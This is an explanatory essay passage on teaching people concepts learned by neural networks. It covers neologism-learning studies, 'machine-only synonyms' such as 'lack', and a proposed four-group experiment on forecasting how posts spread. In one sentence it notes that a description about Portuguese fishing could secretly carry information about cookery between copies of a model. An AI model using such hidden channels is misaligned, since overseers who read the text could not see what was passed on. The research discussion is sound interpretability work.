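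A high score doesn't mean the description is accurate. A second model had compiled each long description from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The description for wrong answers calls for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, whereas the training answers were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. The description scored 127 per cent because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. But a reader would expect the wrong kind of mistake.

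### Synonyms that only machines share

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word trained on one-sentence answers, the list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap to one sentence. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, cutting the median from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they produce the same behaviour in models but seem to people to have unrelated meanings.

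Gemma's own explanation of the new word was made up and didn't help. It described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

Some of the odd synonyms may come from the word that supplied the starting embedding. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for wrong answers began as "single", and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". These synonyms did shift the answers somewhat. Researchers could test whether they have any special connection with the property by comparing them with adjectives chosen at random.

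Plug-in evaluation can't establish that people have understood anything, because machine-only synonyms can pass it. "Lack" passes the test with a model but fails the equivalent test with a person, who would have no idea what to write if asked for "a lack answer". Similarly, a description about Portuguese fishing could carry information about cookery from one copy of a model to another.

They are not evidence of alien concepts, though, because anyone who reads a few "lack" answers can see that the answers are terse. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, "lack" matches the tone of the training answers better than "single-sentence" does, so the odd word led people to notice a quality that their own label did not describe.

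Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, compared with 94.8 per cent for ordinary English instructions. A new word for answers suited to children closed 69.2 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for ordinary instructions. People therefore already had adequate words for both properties. When asked to describe the children's word, the model sometimes produced invented words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to output the new word, which had rarely appeared in the answers the model had been shown.

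*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a version in which the model can also output the new word and is trained on questions that ask it to name, recognise and describe the concept. This may help the model use the word, but its descriptions are weaker evidence of discovery because the researchers trained it to give them.

People had chosen nearly all the concepts in these studies and could already name them. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept when they trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Using the word to ask for such answers produced them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when they gave the model five examples instead. People can now request this property without knowing what makes an answer probable, like the researcher who can only switch unit 3,041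 on and off.

### What would carry over to social patterns

Chess is unusually well suited to teaching because the rules never change, the examples are clean, and a strong program can immediately show the learner a best move. A social pattern usually changes only the odds of an outcome. Suppose a feature in a network is active for half of all posts, and 15 per cent of those posts spread widely, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Someone who studied 20 posts of each sort would, about one time in five, see the posts without the feature spread at least as often as the posts with it. A learner could easily give up on a real pattern or learn it backwards.

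Teachers could avoid most of this noise by showing learners the network's reading for each post instead of what happened to the post. The network gives the same reading every time, so the feedback is as consistent as AlphaZero's choice of move. But learners might get better at imitating the network without getting better at forecasting, so a teaching experiment has to measure both skills.

Who the learners are also matters. In their earlier paper on vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word is useful only if the concept is within the learner's reach, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Schut and colleagues chose world champions for this reason. No one holds a comparable title in forecasting posts, but the closest equivalents might be experienced moderators or people who run popular accounts.

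Social patterns can also disappear while people are still learning them, or change through looping effects once people name them. A first experiment could avoid both problems by using archived posts, whose outcomes are already fixed.

### A teaching experiment

Researchers would start with a network that forecasts how posts spread better than any list of named features allows. They would search it for features using the method suggested for X's small released model, and pick one that nobody has been able to describe. Before picking, they shouldn't discard features that are hard for an AI student to learn.

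They would then randomly assign several hundred people to four groups, all of which practise for the same number of hours:

- The *pattern group* sees posts with the feature's true readings.
- The *shuffled group* sees the same posts with the readings mixed up, which controls for practice and for looking harder.
- The *outcome group* sees the same posts and whether each one spread.
- The *planted group* learns a subtle but describable pattern of equal strength, which checks that the teaching method works.

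Everyone would forecast whether new posts would spread, both before and after the practice. If people gave a probability for one post at a time, someone who had learned the feature perfectly but knew nothing else would need about 1,300 forecasts before the gain in squared error was likely to reach three standard errors. If they instead picked which of two posts had spread, the same person would be right 64 per cent of the time, and about 120 pairs would be enough. Real participants also know other things about posts, so the experiment should measure how much more the pattern group improves than the shuffled group.

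A separate quiz would test whether people had learned the feature itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring a person's grasp of a machine concept by how well they predict its value for new examples. Some quiz posts should come from communities that were not in the lessons, for the same reason that chess players should be tested on Chess960 positions. The researchers should also check that the feature still helps the network forecast the test posts. If it doesn't, people's failure to improve would not be evidence about their ability to learn.

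Finally, the pattern group would write descriptions of the feature, and the researchers would give these to newcomers who had never seen a reading. The researchers could also give them to a language model. A description that helped the model sort posts but didn't help the newcomers would be a social counterpart of "lack".

| Pattern group recognises the feature | Its forecasts improve | Its descriptions help newcomers | Likely explanation |
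|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The pattern only lacked a name |
| Yes | Yes | No | People can learn the pattern but can't yet describe it |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | People already used this information, or don't know how much weight to give it |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | People learned something else that helps with forecasting |
| No | No | No | People couldn't learn the pattern this way, provided the planted group succeeded |

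If the pattern group failed, it should get more time and better teaching before anyone concluded that people couldn't learn the feature. Schut and colleagues think their grandmasters might have learned more without a fixed time limit or with the chance to try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. People learning about posts could similarly change a word or a picture and see how the reading changed.
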